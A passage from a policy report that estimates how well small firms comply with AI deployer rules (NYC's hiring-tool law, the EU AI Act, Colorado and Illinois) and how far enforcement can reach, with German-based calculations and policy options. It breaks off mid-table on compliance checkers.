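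The number of posted audits still puts some limit on how many small firms can have complied. New York City has roughly 200,000 employers. If just 1% of them used a covered tool, 2,000 should have posted audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found 31 organisations that had, or under 2%. The 1% is an assumption, and the search surely missed some employers that posted audits, but it would have had to miss hundreds for the posting rate to reach even 20%.

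### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

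Some complaints may never have reached the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never got there. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

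Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. The department asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will rarely know that the employer used a tool, let alone which one, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints.

The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures. One company could account for several of the potential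 violations, and the city hadn't confirmed them, so the figures don't show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers whose audits researchers had already found. If the law covered 2,000 employers, reviewing 32 in two years would mean reaching 0.8% of them a year, not far from the rate for US workplace safety inspections. But an employer that had posted nothing couldn't appear on the lists, so its chance of review was close to zero. Most inspectorates instead try to visit the firms they think are most likely to be breaking the rules.

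Opinions differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allowed proactive investigations but that the department rarely conducted them. In June 2025 the department's then commissioner gave the City Council a practical reason: the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga said the department had taken an "education-first approach", holding roundtables and informing business associations and community groups, but the Comptroller's staff thought it had done little outreach.

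The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. Under null compliance, such evidence would be unlikely to appear unless the department looked for it. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for clearer complaint instructions and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

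### New York in 2026

The department now has a more assertive leader in Mayor Zohran Mamdani's commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff and that the department has a new research and analytics division. The firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale sells advice on regulatory investigations, so it has an interest in making them sound likely.

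The department also has to divide its attention between hiring software and other work. Its early initiatives under Levine have covered hidden fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In January 2026 it had only about 387 staff for all its work, according to Hearing Hearings, a website that summarises council hearings.

In August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and listed no cases. This is weak evidence of inactivity, since the department may announce cases elsewhere.

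intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a City Council bill from May that would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement but, according to Hoodline, couldn't impose penalties. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports on an October council hearing on AI, where Levine appeared shortly after giving a speech that stressed enforcing existing laws.

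### Authorities in the European Union

EU countries were slow to set up enforcement of the AI Act. Each had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found only 8 of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

The list probably overstated the delay. For *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) searched national laws and decrees as well as EU records, and found some authorities that were not yet in the Commission's databases. By September 2026 the resulting database contained 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Bulgaria and Iceland had still not settled their arrangements.

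About two-thirds of the countries, including France, Italy and Ireland, divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms. Most of the others give it mainly to one body. Spain created a new agency, while the Netherlands chose its data protection authority. Existing regulators know how to run an investigation, but like New York's department, they may have to enforce a new law without extra staff or expertise. Many data protection authorities were short-staffed before they took on any AI work. Dividing the work could also leave a small firm unsure which regulator to ask for advice.

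The number of authorities doesn't indicate how many inspectors they have. Suppose an AI inspector could make 80 checks a year, the pace of British food hygiene staff. Checking 1% of the EU's roughly 300,000 deployers with 10 or more staff would then take about 38 inspectors, or fewer than one per authority. If microenterprises brought the total to 1.7 million, checking 1% would take about 210 inspectors. These numbers are small for the whole EU, but reviewing a deployer's human oversight would probably take longer than inspecting a kitchen, and the same staff must also supervise providers.

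An enforcement record has had little time to develop. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the act's chapter on market surveillance has applied only since August 2026. Any cases brought under that chapter come from a four-month period, which is too short to estimate a yearly rate. Before that chapter applied, the EU had also softened the literacy duty, which makes a breach harder to prove.

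### Records that deployers lack

An authority that does contact a small deployer may find few records to inspect. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes mainly from lawyers and auditors who sell compliance services, and their clients tend to be large. DLA Piper advises employers to start by listing all their hiring software and how they weigh each tool's output. WilmerHale gives similar advice and also suggests deciding in advance which records to keep. This advice suggests that many clients may not already have such a list, but neither firm reports how many do.

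The published audits give firmer evidence of gaps, though again mostly from large organisations. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In 62%, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also list data requirements and reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits. They work for the company that offers the software.

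Small firms may never have held some of these records. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's systems and training data. A 30-person firm could write down when it switched on the ranking feature and who reads the results, but it couldn't reconstruct how the software scored an applicant last spring unless the vendor had kept the data and would share it.

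### From a city law to national ones

Some of New York's difficulties come from the wording of its law. Wright and colleagues recommended that future laws define the tools they cover by purpose, not by how much weight an employer says it gives them. The AI Act largely does this. Software that a provider intends for filtering job applications is normally high-risk, however much the manager relies on it. A deployer would find it harder to argue that the rules don't cover its software, but an authority would still have to discover which firms use such software.

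Colorado's act is closer to New York City's law. Its test is broader, covering technology that "materially influences" a decision, but employers still have to judge whether their own use meets it. A missing notice on a Colorado careers page will therefore be as ambiguous as a missing audit on a New York one.

Colorado's notice requirement should be easier to comply with, however. The notice reveals that the employer uses the software but not how different groups fare, so it gives a plaintiff's lawyer much less evidence. New York requires a notice too, and even fewer employers posted a notice than an audit. But a New York employer that posts a notice without an audit reveals that it is breaking the law, so the city's figures can't show how many employers would post a notice if the law required nothing else.

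A city law is also easier to avoid than a national one. One employer in the student search had switched off its tools for New York jobs. A company that hires across the country loses little by this, but under a national law it would have to comply or stop using the tools altogether. A small firm whose only office is in the city faces that choice even under a city law.

The shortage of complaints is more likely to recur elsewhere, because applicants usually depend on the employer to tell them about the software. Colorado requires an explanation after each rejection, but an employer that has never heard of the act won't send one.

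Illinois may offer a better comparison for small employers. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), changes to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 forbid discriminatory uses of AI and require employers to give notice of certain uses. The Act covers employers with as few as one employee and doesn't require them to publish a bias audit. Researchers could compare how often Illinois and New York employers give notice if they first established which employers use the software.

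## An estimate of awareness, compliance and enforcement reach for AI rules

Nobody has yet measured how many small deployers comply with AI rules, but evidence from older laws and the first AI surveys is enough for a rough calculation. Germany is the best country to use, because its government has estimated how much staff time the AI Act requires and several surveys of German firms have covered AI. Many of the inputs are judgments, so the ranges are wide.

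### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Ignorance is common in both surveys and experiments. Half of Dutch entrepreneurs didn't know the AI Act in 2025, and in the German letter trial only about one in eight of the notified website owners who answered a survey had known about the fault on their site. In all but a few surveys, larger firms know more.

The evidence on compliance conflicts. For the Dutch economics ministry, de Jong and Klöne (2025, *Flitspeiling mkb-ondernemers*) surveyed 682 owners and managers of firms with up to 250 staff about the GDPR. Sixty percent said their firm complied fully or largely, yet on average they had never heard of, or knew only by name, 2.4 of the nine duties listed in the survey. The average was 4.9 among respondents who reported weaker compliance, so the claims are somewhat informative.

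The survey results include little about differences between small and large firms. Respondents from firms with up to 25 staff were more likely than those from larger firms never to have heard of six of the nine duties. For example, 38% had never heard of the duty to assess the impact of high-risk data processing. But they were about as likely to say they complied.

Outside checks find much lower compliance. In the largest cookie crawl, about 95% of the sites that tracked visitors had at least one potential violation. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since a manager can describe a firm as "largely" compliant despite a few faults, while the crawl counted every site with even one potential violation.

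Surveys of readiness for the AI Act have a similar problem. Legal AIR's *Dutch businesses are not prepared for the arrival of the AI Act* gives an average compliance score of 56% for the companies in one study, and the IT magazine Computable reports an average of 58% in a 90-question survey. These averages don't show how many firms comply, because every firm could meet 58% of the requirements without any of them complying fully. Most firms in the second survey also said they had encountered no risks in their datasets in two years, which the researcher considered unlikely.

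Inspection records can lead to very different estimates of compliance rates. Inspectors found violations in more than 85% of Maryland's safety inspections, while 97% of UK food businesses were rated satisfactory or better.

Different duties therefore call for different evidence.

| What to estimate | Evidence that deserves most weight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Telephone surveys that draw firms from a register | Interested firms answer more often |
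| Posting a notice or label | Outside checks | Outsiders can't tell which firms owe one |
| Fixing a fault after a warning | Randomised trials | Researchers have mostly tested cheap fixes |
| Oversight, logs and training | Inspections of randomly chosen firms | No such inspections exist yet for AI |

### How the chain works

The number of small firms that knowingly comply with a duty is

small firms that use AI × share with a covered use × share aware × share that understands the duty × share that acts × share that acts adequately.

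The compliance rate is the product of the last four shares. Each share is conditional on the step before it, so the share that acts is a share of the firms that understand the duty.

Each rate in this formula should be a share of the group that met the previous condition, not of the whole population. In the Dutch survey, 50% of entrepreneurs knew the AI Act, 7% were well informed and 2 to 3% were preparing for it. Multiplying these population rates (0.5 × 0.07 × 0.025) gives 0.09%, about a thirtieth of the roughly 2.5% who were preparing. The conditional shares are 50%, 14% (7 ÷ 50) and 36% (2.5 ÷ 7, if everyone preparing was well informed), and their product is 2.5%.

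Germany has roughly 400,000 firms with 10 to 249 staff. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, 29% of small and 45% of medium-sized firms used AI in late 2024, which gives a low estimate of about 30%, or 120,000 firms. Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (March 2026) reported that 41% of firms with 20 or more staff used AI. Use is lower among the smallest of these firms but has been rising quickly, so the central estimate is 40% (160,000 firms) and the high estimate is 50% (200,000). Microenterprises are left for the staffing calculation because few of them hire often enough to need ranking software.

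Some deployers may not realise that they are deployers, because a manager who doesn't know about an employee's chatbot can't know that the law applies to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, although only 18% of firms used it in a business function. The Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid) found that individual employees mainly led the use of AI in 48.9% of the Flemish firms that had it.

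### A visible duty: telling customers they face a chatbot

EU law normally places this duty on the chatbot's provider, but the estimate assumes it falls on every firm with a customer chatbot. This is a useful test because few duties could be simpler.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms that use AI | 120,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | German surveys, 2024 to 2026 |
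| Have a customer chatbot | 10% | 20% | 40% | Guess |
| Know that the law applies | 30% | 40% | 55% | Awareness ranges for small and medium-sized firms, weighted by number |
| Understand the duty | 50% | 70% | 85% | Dutch knowledge of the GDPR's privacy statement (high) |
| Act | 45% | 60% | 85% | German site owners after a privacy message (low) or a letter (central); UK public bodies with an accessibility statement (high) |
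| Act adequately | 45% | 75% | 95% | Cookie banners with a fully compliant design (low) |
| Compliance rate | 3% | 13% | 38% | Product of the last four shares |

With the central values, 32,000 firms have a customer chatbot and about 4,000 of them comply:

160,000 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 4,000.

The share of firms with a chatbot is the weakest input. The Bundesnetzagentur found that nearly 70% of AI users applied AI in marketing and sales, but much of that use is probably writing text. This input affects the number of firms but not the compliance rate.

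For understanding, de Jong and Klöne found that 77% of respondents knew at least roughly what the GDPR was and 66% knew at least roughly what the duty to publish a privacy statement involved. If everyone in the second group was also in the first, 86% (66 ÷ 77) of those who knew what the GDPR was also understood the duty. That is a high estimate to use for AI rules, because these firms had had seven years to learn the GDPR's rules and rated their own knowledge. Official advice to entrepreneurs can also be unclear about who has which duty. KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* said that users of AI must make clear to customers that a chatbot isn't human, but didn't mention that the act puts this duty on the provider.

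The central value for adequacy is higher than most outside checks would support, because a one-line notice is harder to get wrong than a cookie banner. A firm could still hide the line below the chat window or show it only after the conversation has started.

A recent German registration duty provides a rough check on the result. Germany's new cybersecurity law, which follows the EU's NIS-2 directive, required about 29,850 firms to register with an authority. By 20 March 2026, about two weeks after the deadline, roughly 11,500 (38.5%) had done so, according to the trade site MyBusinessFuture. Registration is a single, simple act, and the law mostly covers firms with at least 50 staff, so small deployers would probably be less likely to comply with a new duty of their own. That makes 38% a sensible upper value for compliance with the chatbot notice.

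### A hidden duty: competent oversight of a hiring tool

Article 26 won't apply to hiring software until December 2027. The next table gives estimates of how many firms would comply if the article applied now and they knew only what they know today.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms that use AI | 120,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | As above |
| Use it to score or filter applicants | 3% | 8% | 24% | AI users that apply it anywhere in personnel management (high) |
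| Know that the law applies | 30% | 40% | 55% | As above |
| Understand the duty | 15% | 30% | 60% | Well-informed Dutch entrepreneurs (low); Dutch knowledge of GDPR impact assessments (high) |
| Act | 30% | 45% | 60% | Dutch entrepreneurs preparing for the act (low); small (central) and medium-sized (high) German firms that build AI skills |
| Act adequately | 10% | 35% | 65% | Accessibility statements before (low) and after (high) official monitoring; "reject" buttons that work (central) |
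| Compliance rate | 0.1% | 2% | 13% | Product of the last four shares |

The central values give 12,800 firms with a covered tool, of which about 240 comply:

160,000 × 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.35 ≈ 240.

Surveys don't directly measure how many firms use hiring tools. The Bundesnetzagentur's figure of 24% for personnel management includes rotas and job adverts. In an August 2026 release, Bitkom reported that 14% of firms used AI to help new staff settle in and 13% to handle staff requests, but neither use involves choosing between applicants. The central value assumes that about a third of the firms with AI in personnel management use it to score or filter applicants.

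The values for understanding are much lower than those for the chatbot notice. Among the Dutch managers who knew what the GDPR was, at most 61% (47 ÷ 77) knew even roughly what an impact assessment involved, and at most 17% (13 ÷ 77) knew it well. A German manager who reads "human oversight" can reasonably think that glancing at the ranking is enough.

The evidence for the last two steps is indirect. A firm may train staff in AI without giving anyone the authority to overrule the hiring software. The central value for adequacy comes from the cookie crawl, in which 35% of "reject" buttons stopped the tracking. Those buttons resemble an appointed overseer in that an outsider can see that they exist but not whether they do anything. The high value is generous because UK public bodies reached it only after official monitors had sent each of them a report.

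In both tables, the outer columns assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a narrower range would be more realistic, at 6 to 22% for the chatbot notice and 0.4 to 5% for oversight. These ranges come from taking the logarithm of each input's low value divided by its central value, squaring these logarithms, adding them and taking the square root, then doing the same for the high values. But the errors are probably not fully independent. If keen firms answer surveys more often, for example, the values for awareness, understanding and action are all too high.

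### How many firms the authority can check

Enforcement reach is simpler to estimate:

inspectors × cases per inspector per year ÷ covered firms.

The Bundesnetzagentur has been responsible for market surveillance and complaints under the AI Act since 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), puts the agency's needs for this work at 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. It allows 1,708,800 minutes a year for market surveillance. Elsewhere it equates 4.6 posts with 441,600 minutes, which is 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) per post. At that rate, market surveillance gets 17.8 posts, complaints 5.8 and fines 1.7. The minutes for all the agency's tasks add up to 43 posts, the total for specialists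 and support staff combined, which suggests that these figures include support staff and that the number of inspectors is lower.

These staff must also supervise providers, so if half of the 17.8 posts are assigned to small deployers, about nine inspectors will cover them. The bill doesn't estimate cases per year because the authorities had little comparable work to base a number on. US federal safety inspectors average 49 inspections a year (30,283 ÷ 618), and British food hygiene staff do about 80 checks. France's data protection authority makes roughly one inspection a year per employee, counting all staff. At 50 cases a year, an inspector has 32 hours for each, which seems reasonable for a firm with one or two AI tools.

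Nine inspectors would then check 450 firms a year, or 0.28% of the 160,000. A pessimistic case, with a quarter of the 17.8 posts, 10 cases per inspector and 200,000 firms, gives 0.02%. An optimistic case, with all the posts, 80 cases per inspector and 120,000 firms, gives 1.2%. In the earlier example, a fine of €60,000 deterred a firm only if the chance of detection was at least 5% a year.

The agency may not have even these inspectors. An earlier draft of the bill had put the need at 99.7 specialist posts, three times as many. In August 2026, *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's digital services and platforms area, although its staff fell far short of the calculated need. That area also handles EU laws on online platforms and data. The German states would get far more staff time for market surveillance, equal to about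 172 posts, but mostly to check AI in regulated products such as machinery. Those checks would not cover a furniture maker's hiring software.

The next table shows how many inspectors Germany would need to check 1% or 5% of firms each year. The last row adds about 700,000 microenterprises, or 28% of roughly 2.5 million.

| Firms to cover | 1% a year, 50 cases each | 5% a year, 50 cases each | 1% a year, 10 cases each | 5% a year, 10 cases each |
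|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 small firms with hiring tools | 3 | 13 | 13 | 64 |
| 160,000 small firms that use AI | 32 | 160 | 160 | 800 |
| 860,000, including microenterprises | 172 | 860 | 860 | 4,300 |

The authority could afford to check 5% of the firms with hiring tools if it knew which firms they were. Without a list, it would have to pick AI users at random, and only one in 12.5 would have a hiring tool. A list would therefore help as much as having 12.5 times as many inspectors.

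Inspectors can check visible duties without visiting firms. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists remote monitoring among the authorities' powers. If opening a chat window and saving the evidence takes 15 minutes, one inspector could check 1,600 firms in three months, or 5% of the 32,000 with chatbots. Remote checks like this would greatly increase enforcement reach for notices but not for oversight.

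### Counting people instead of firms

A compliance rate that counts firms gives a company with 5,000 staff the same weight as one with 12. People who deal with AI at work, or are ranked by it when they apply for jobs, are more likely to encounter it at a large employer. In the US data, 18% of firms used AI, and these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The average firm using AI therefore employed 1.8 times as many people as the average firm overall, and more than twice as many as the average firm not using it. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% of very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors used AI.

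To see how much this matters for oversight, suppose that 90% of large firms are aware of the rules, 60% of those understand them, and 78% of those that understand them act. The last figure is the share of large German firms that take steps on AI skills. If 35% of the firms that act do so adequately, as in the central estimate for small firms, 15% of large firms comply. The table combines this rate with the EU's numbers of AI users and rounded average staff numbers. The rates for the two smaller size classes are consistent with the German central estimate of 2%.

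| Staff | EU firms using AI | Average staff (assumed) | Total staff | Compliance with oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 210,000 | 20 | 4.2 million | 1.5% |
| 50–249 | 65,000 | 100 | 6.5 million | 3.5% |
| 250 or more | 25,000 | 1,000 | 25 million | 15% |

About 3% of these firms would comply, but they would employ 11% of the staff. To protect the most people per inspection, an authority would therefore start with large employers, which are also easier to find.

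The gap exists only if large firms comply better, and the evidence for that is mixed. Large firms know more about the rules and provide more training, but popular websites ignored refusals of tracking more often than obscure ones did, and researchers found New York bias audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. If only 5% of large firms complied, about 4% of staff would work at compliant firms. Staff numbers are also a rough proxy for the number of people affected, because a small firm that attracts 200 applicants for five vacancies affects far more people than it employs.

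Weighting by people can also hide who is unprotected. Even if every large firm complied, about 30% of the staff in the table would still work for small and medium-sized firms where oversight was almost always inadequate.

### What would change the estimate most

The next table moves one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others central.

| Input | Chatbot notice (central 13%) | Oversight (central 1.9%) |
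|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 9–17% | 1.4–2.6% |
| Understanding | 9–15% | 0.9–3.8% |
| Acting | 9–18% | 1.3–2.5% |
| Acting adequately | 8–16% | 0.5–3.5% |

All four inputs matter about equally for the chatbot notice, while the quality of the action matters most for oversight, followed by understanding. If every covered firm knew that the law applied, and the later shares stayed the same, compliance would rise to 32% for the notice but only 4.7% for oversight. Both figures are probably too high, because newly informed firms are unlikely to do as well as firms that already knew.

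The chain leaves out firms that comply without knowing it. If chatbot vendors switched on the notice for half of the firms that wouldn't otherwise comply, the rate would rise from 13% to 56%. Accidental compliance is harder to imagine with oversight, but an experienced owner who reads every application and often disagrees with the ranking may already do most of what Article 26 requires. If 5% of the firms that wouldn't otherwise comply had an owner like this, compliance would rise from 2% to about 7%. There is no evidence on how common accidental compliance is, so leaving it out could matter more than any input in the table.

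A study could avoid the problem by randomly sampling firms with hiring tools, whether or not they had heard of the law, and planting wrong scores in their software. With 400 firms, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points for a true rate of 7% and 1.4 points for a true rate of 2%, small enough to tell the two rates apart. This single measurement would replace the last four links of the chain.

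Finding those 400 firms would be harder. If 40% of firms use AI and 8% of those use it to score or filter applicants, only 3.2% of all firms qualify. A survey of 800 would find about 26, and finding 400 would take answers from about 12,500. The cheapest approach would be to add one question to an existing large survey. KfW Research (2026), the research arm of Germany's development bank, already uses its regular panel to estimate AI use among all small and medium-sized firms. It could ask whether any software scores, ranks or filters a firm's job applicants, avoiding the term "AI" because some managers wouldn't apply it to their own software.

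The most uncertain inputs to the reach estimate are the number of inspectors who check deployers and the number of cases each can handle. Market surveillance authorities must report to the European Commission every year, and their reports would settle both inputs if they counted deployers separately from providers, gave the size of each firm checked and recorded the hours each case took. To help estimate compliance too, the reports would need to list any random checks separately.

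## Ways to make deployer duties work among small firms

Hiring a few more inspectors would change little if only about 2% of small German deployers would meet the oversight duty today and the authority could check about 0.3% of small AI users a year. Lawmakers could instead apply the duties to fewer firms, require less of each one, help firms comply or find cheaper ways to check on them. All of these options leave the duties with deployers.

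### Exempting small firms

A size exemption lets an authority concentrate on fewer firms. The table assumes 100 inspectors across the EU, each handling 50 cases a year, and an average of two staff in microenterprises that use AI. It uses the rough deployer counts given earlier.

| Firms exempt | Deployers still covered | Share checked in a year | Share of deployers' staff who work at exempt firms |
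|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 million | 0.3% | 0% |
| Under 10 staff | 300,000 | 1.7% | 7% |
| Under 50 staff | 90,000 | 5.6% | 18% |
| Under 250 staff | 25,000 | 20% | 35% |

In the earlier deterrence example, a firm with €20 million in turnover broke even at a 0.5% chance of detection if it faced the maximum fine. Exempting microenterprises alone could therefore make compliance worthwhile for many of the larger firms. But the exemption also removes protection from everyone who applies for a job or a loan at the smallest firms, and these applicants are not included in the last column.

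Size is also a poor guide to risk. An online lender with eight staff could score 100,000 loan applicants a year using rented software, while a furniture maker with 60 staff might rank 400 job applicants. A 50-person threshold would exempt the lender and cover the furniture maker.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) discusses the same problem in the rules for developers of the largest AI models. It accepts company size as a practical way to spare SMEs or focus enforcement, but points out that developers below the size threshold can still cause the harm. It therefore recommends that the law define the risk separately from who must act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sets a sharp cutoff based on whatever can be measured.

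*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that the number of users may be a better measure for deployers, and recommends combining several criteria. The next table applies three possible thresholds to the lender and the furniture maker.

| Threshold | Lender (8 staff, 100,000 applicants) | Furniture maker (60 staff, 400 applicants) | What the authority must find out |
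|---|---|---|---|
| 50 staff | Exempt | Covered | Headcount, which other public bodies often know |
| Listed high-risk use | Covered | Covered | What the firm uses its software for |
| 1,000 people scored a year | Covered | Exempt | How many people the firm scores |

A threshold based on the number of people a firm scores fits the risk better, but usually only the firm and its vendor know that number. Such a threshold can also miss a fault in a product that many small firms use. If 1,000 employers with 200 applicants each use the same product, it ranks 200,000 people, yet no employer reaches a threshold of 1,000. A law could partly address these problems by requiring a notice from every firm with a listed use and imposing heavier duties only on firms that score more than 1,000 people a year.

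### Fewer and simpler duties

Colorado chose to lighten deployers' duties rather than exempt small firms. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the state's new act dropped the heaviest duties along with the exemption for small deployers.

A disclosure notice can take very little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its chatbot against the AI Act's disclosure rule. The chatbot's name, icon and opening message already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so the company only had to document this. An inspector could confirm all three by opening the chat window.

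Deployers covered by Article 27 must notify the authority of the results of their impact assessment, so the authority can count the firms that have filed one. But it can't tell from the document whether a firm described the likely harm honestly or follows its own oversight plan.

Lawmakers could also make a hidden duty more concrete. For example, they could require employers to open at least ten low-ranked applications before rejecting anyone, instead of requiring competent oversight. If firms understood this rule, and carried it out adequately, as often as in the central estimate for the chatbot notice, the central compliance rate for oversight would rise from 2% to about 9% (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.75) without extra inspections. Fairman and Yapp's study of food businesses suggests that small firms would welcome such a rule, since many owners did what the inspector specified and little else.

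Making a duty lighter can make it harder to enforce, as with the softened literacy duty.

When a duty is visible, firms may do only the part that others can see. In the largest cookie crawl, most websites with a "reject" button kept tracking visitors who clicked it. Similarly, a manager can open ten applications without reading them. Some visible duties make this harder by giving outsiders a reason to ask questions. Colorado's rejection notice, for example, tells applicants that software played a part and that they can ask for human review. If employers also had to report how many reviews they did and how many changed the outcome, the authority would have reason to question an employer that reported 50 reviews and no changes, though the employer might have a good explanation.

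### Registering deployers

Food inspectors can find cafés because cafés have to register, but the AI Act's EU database mostly lists the products that providers register, not the private businesses that use them.

Deployers must register only if they are public authorities, EU bodies or persons acting on their behalf. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, they register themselves, select the system and record that they use it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a test version of the database site, confirms that other deployers don't have to register. The 30-person furniture maker therefore won't appear in the database, although its recruitment software should. A small contractor that assesses benefit claims for a town council might have to register, because it arguably acts on the council's behalf. The European Commission's *Article 49* page shows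 that police, migration and border uses go into a restricted section, which the public can't see.

Extending registration to private deployers would save inspectors a lot of searching. In the German estimate, a list of firms with hiring tools helped as much as having 12.5 times the staff. But the early registration rate under Germany's new cybersecurity law was 38.5%, which suggests that many firms would not sign up.

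If the same share of the 12,800 small German firms with hiring tools registered, the list would contain about 4,900 names. An authority that used all 450 of its yearly checks on the list would inspect 9% of the registered firms. Firms would then risk inspection only if they registered, so the authority would miss those that had never heard of the law.

The authority could reduce this problem by reserving some checks for unregistered firms, or by giving registered firms longer to correct mistakes. The government could also add a question about hiring software to a form that employers already file, such as a payroll return. Firms would then get on the list without having to know about AI law, though the government would need legal permission to share the answers. Some firms would still answer wrongly because they don't realise that their software ranks people.

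### Automated checks

Regulators already check websites in bulk, as UK regulators have done for cookies and accessibility. No authority seems to have published a comparable scan under an AI law, although chatbot notices and labels on AI-generated content would be obvious things to check.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a scanner visits 100,000 websites, of which 2,000 lack a required notice. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will produce 1,800 correct reports and 4,900 wrong ones. A person who spent five minutes checking each report would need about 560 hours, or a third of a working year, which is little work for a search of 100,000 sites. If the authority skipped this check and sent letters automatically, it would wrongly accuse nearly 5,000 firms and give them reason to ignore its next letter.

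Software can find more if it has access to a firm's records. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) tested automated checks on an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day in a regulated field. The checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed. In one, the company had repeatedly rebuilt the chatbot's document collection without reassessing the risks, while the rate of made-up answers on test questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. In another, staff reviewed only a sample of 50 answers. The test covered a single system, and the checks and the audit could both have missed the same problems. The system also had unusually good records, and a furniture maker with a software subscription has no comparable version histories or logs to examine.

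Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write that an automated inspector would need information that covers everything relevant to the law, is up to date, and can be verified if it comes from someone the inspector has no reason to trust. They consider passing a system that breaks the rules especially harmful, because nobody then fixes the fault. Verifying information without direct access to the system is still an open research problem, so for now an automated inspector of small deployers would mostly have to rely on what they sent it.

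AI could still save inspectors time by reading policies, contracts and answers to questionnaires. If it cut the average German case from 32 hours to 8, nine inspectors could handle 1,800 firms a year, or 1.1% of small AI users. The gain might be smaller, because firms can also use AI to write convincing accounts of oversight that nobody carries out. Inspectors would have to spend some of the time saved interviewing staff or testing the software.

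### Help and compliance checkers

To help deployers, the European Union's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for impact assessments, including an automated version, and the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to meet the literacy duty. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, complains that its members asked for templates and tools but mostly got changes to the legal text. Many of its members build AI and want lighter rules, but firms that only use AI need templates at least as much.

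Regulatory sandboxes, by contrast, will do little for most small deployers. They are supervised environments where companies develop and test AI systems before putting them on the market, and the furniture maker has nothing to test. Each member state must have access to one by 2 August 2027. *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025) reported that only Spain had one ready by May 2025 and that ten member states had not proposed the necessary legislation.

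Toffaletti, who heads a European association of small digital firms, wanted enforcement of the high-risk rules against SMEs to start only six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were in place. This would spare firms from guessing what the rules mean. But one late standard could postpone every duty, even those that don't depend on a technical standard, such as telling applicants about the software.

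Online compliance checkers are the form of help that a small firm is most likely to find by itself. The user typically answers questions about an AI system and receives a report on its risk category and the duties that apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of these tools and studied 12 in detail. They counted how many of the 12 covered each of 18 articles, including these seven:

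| Subject | Checkers that cover it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
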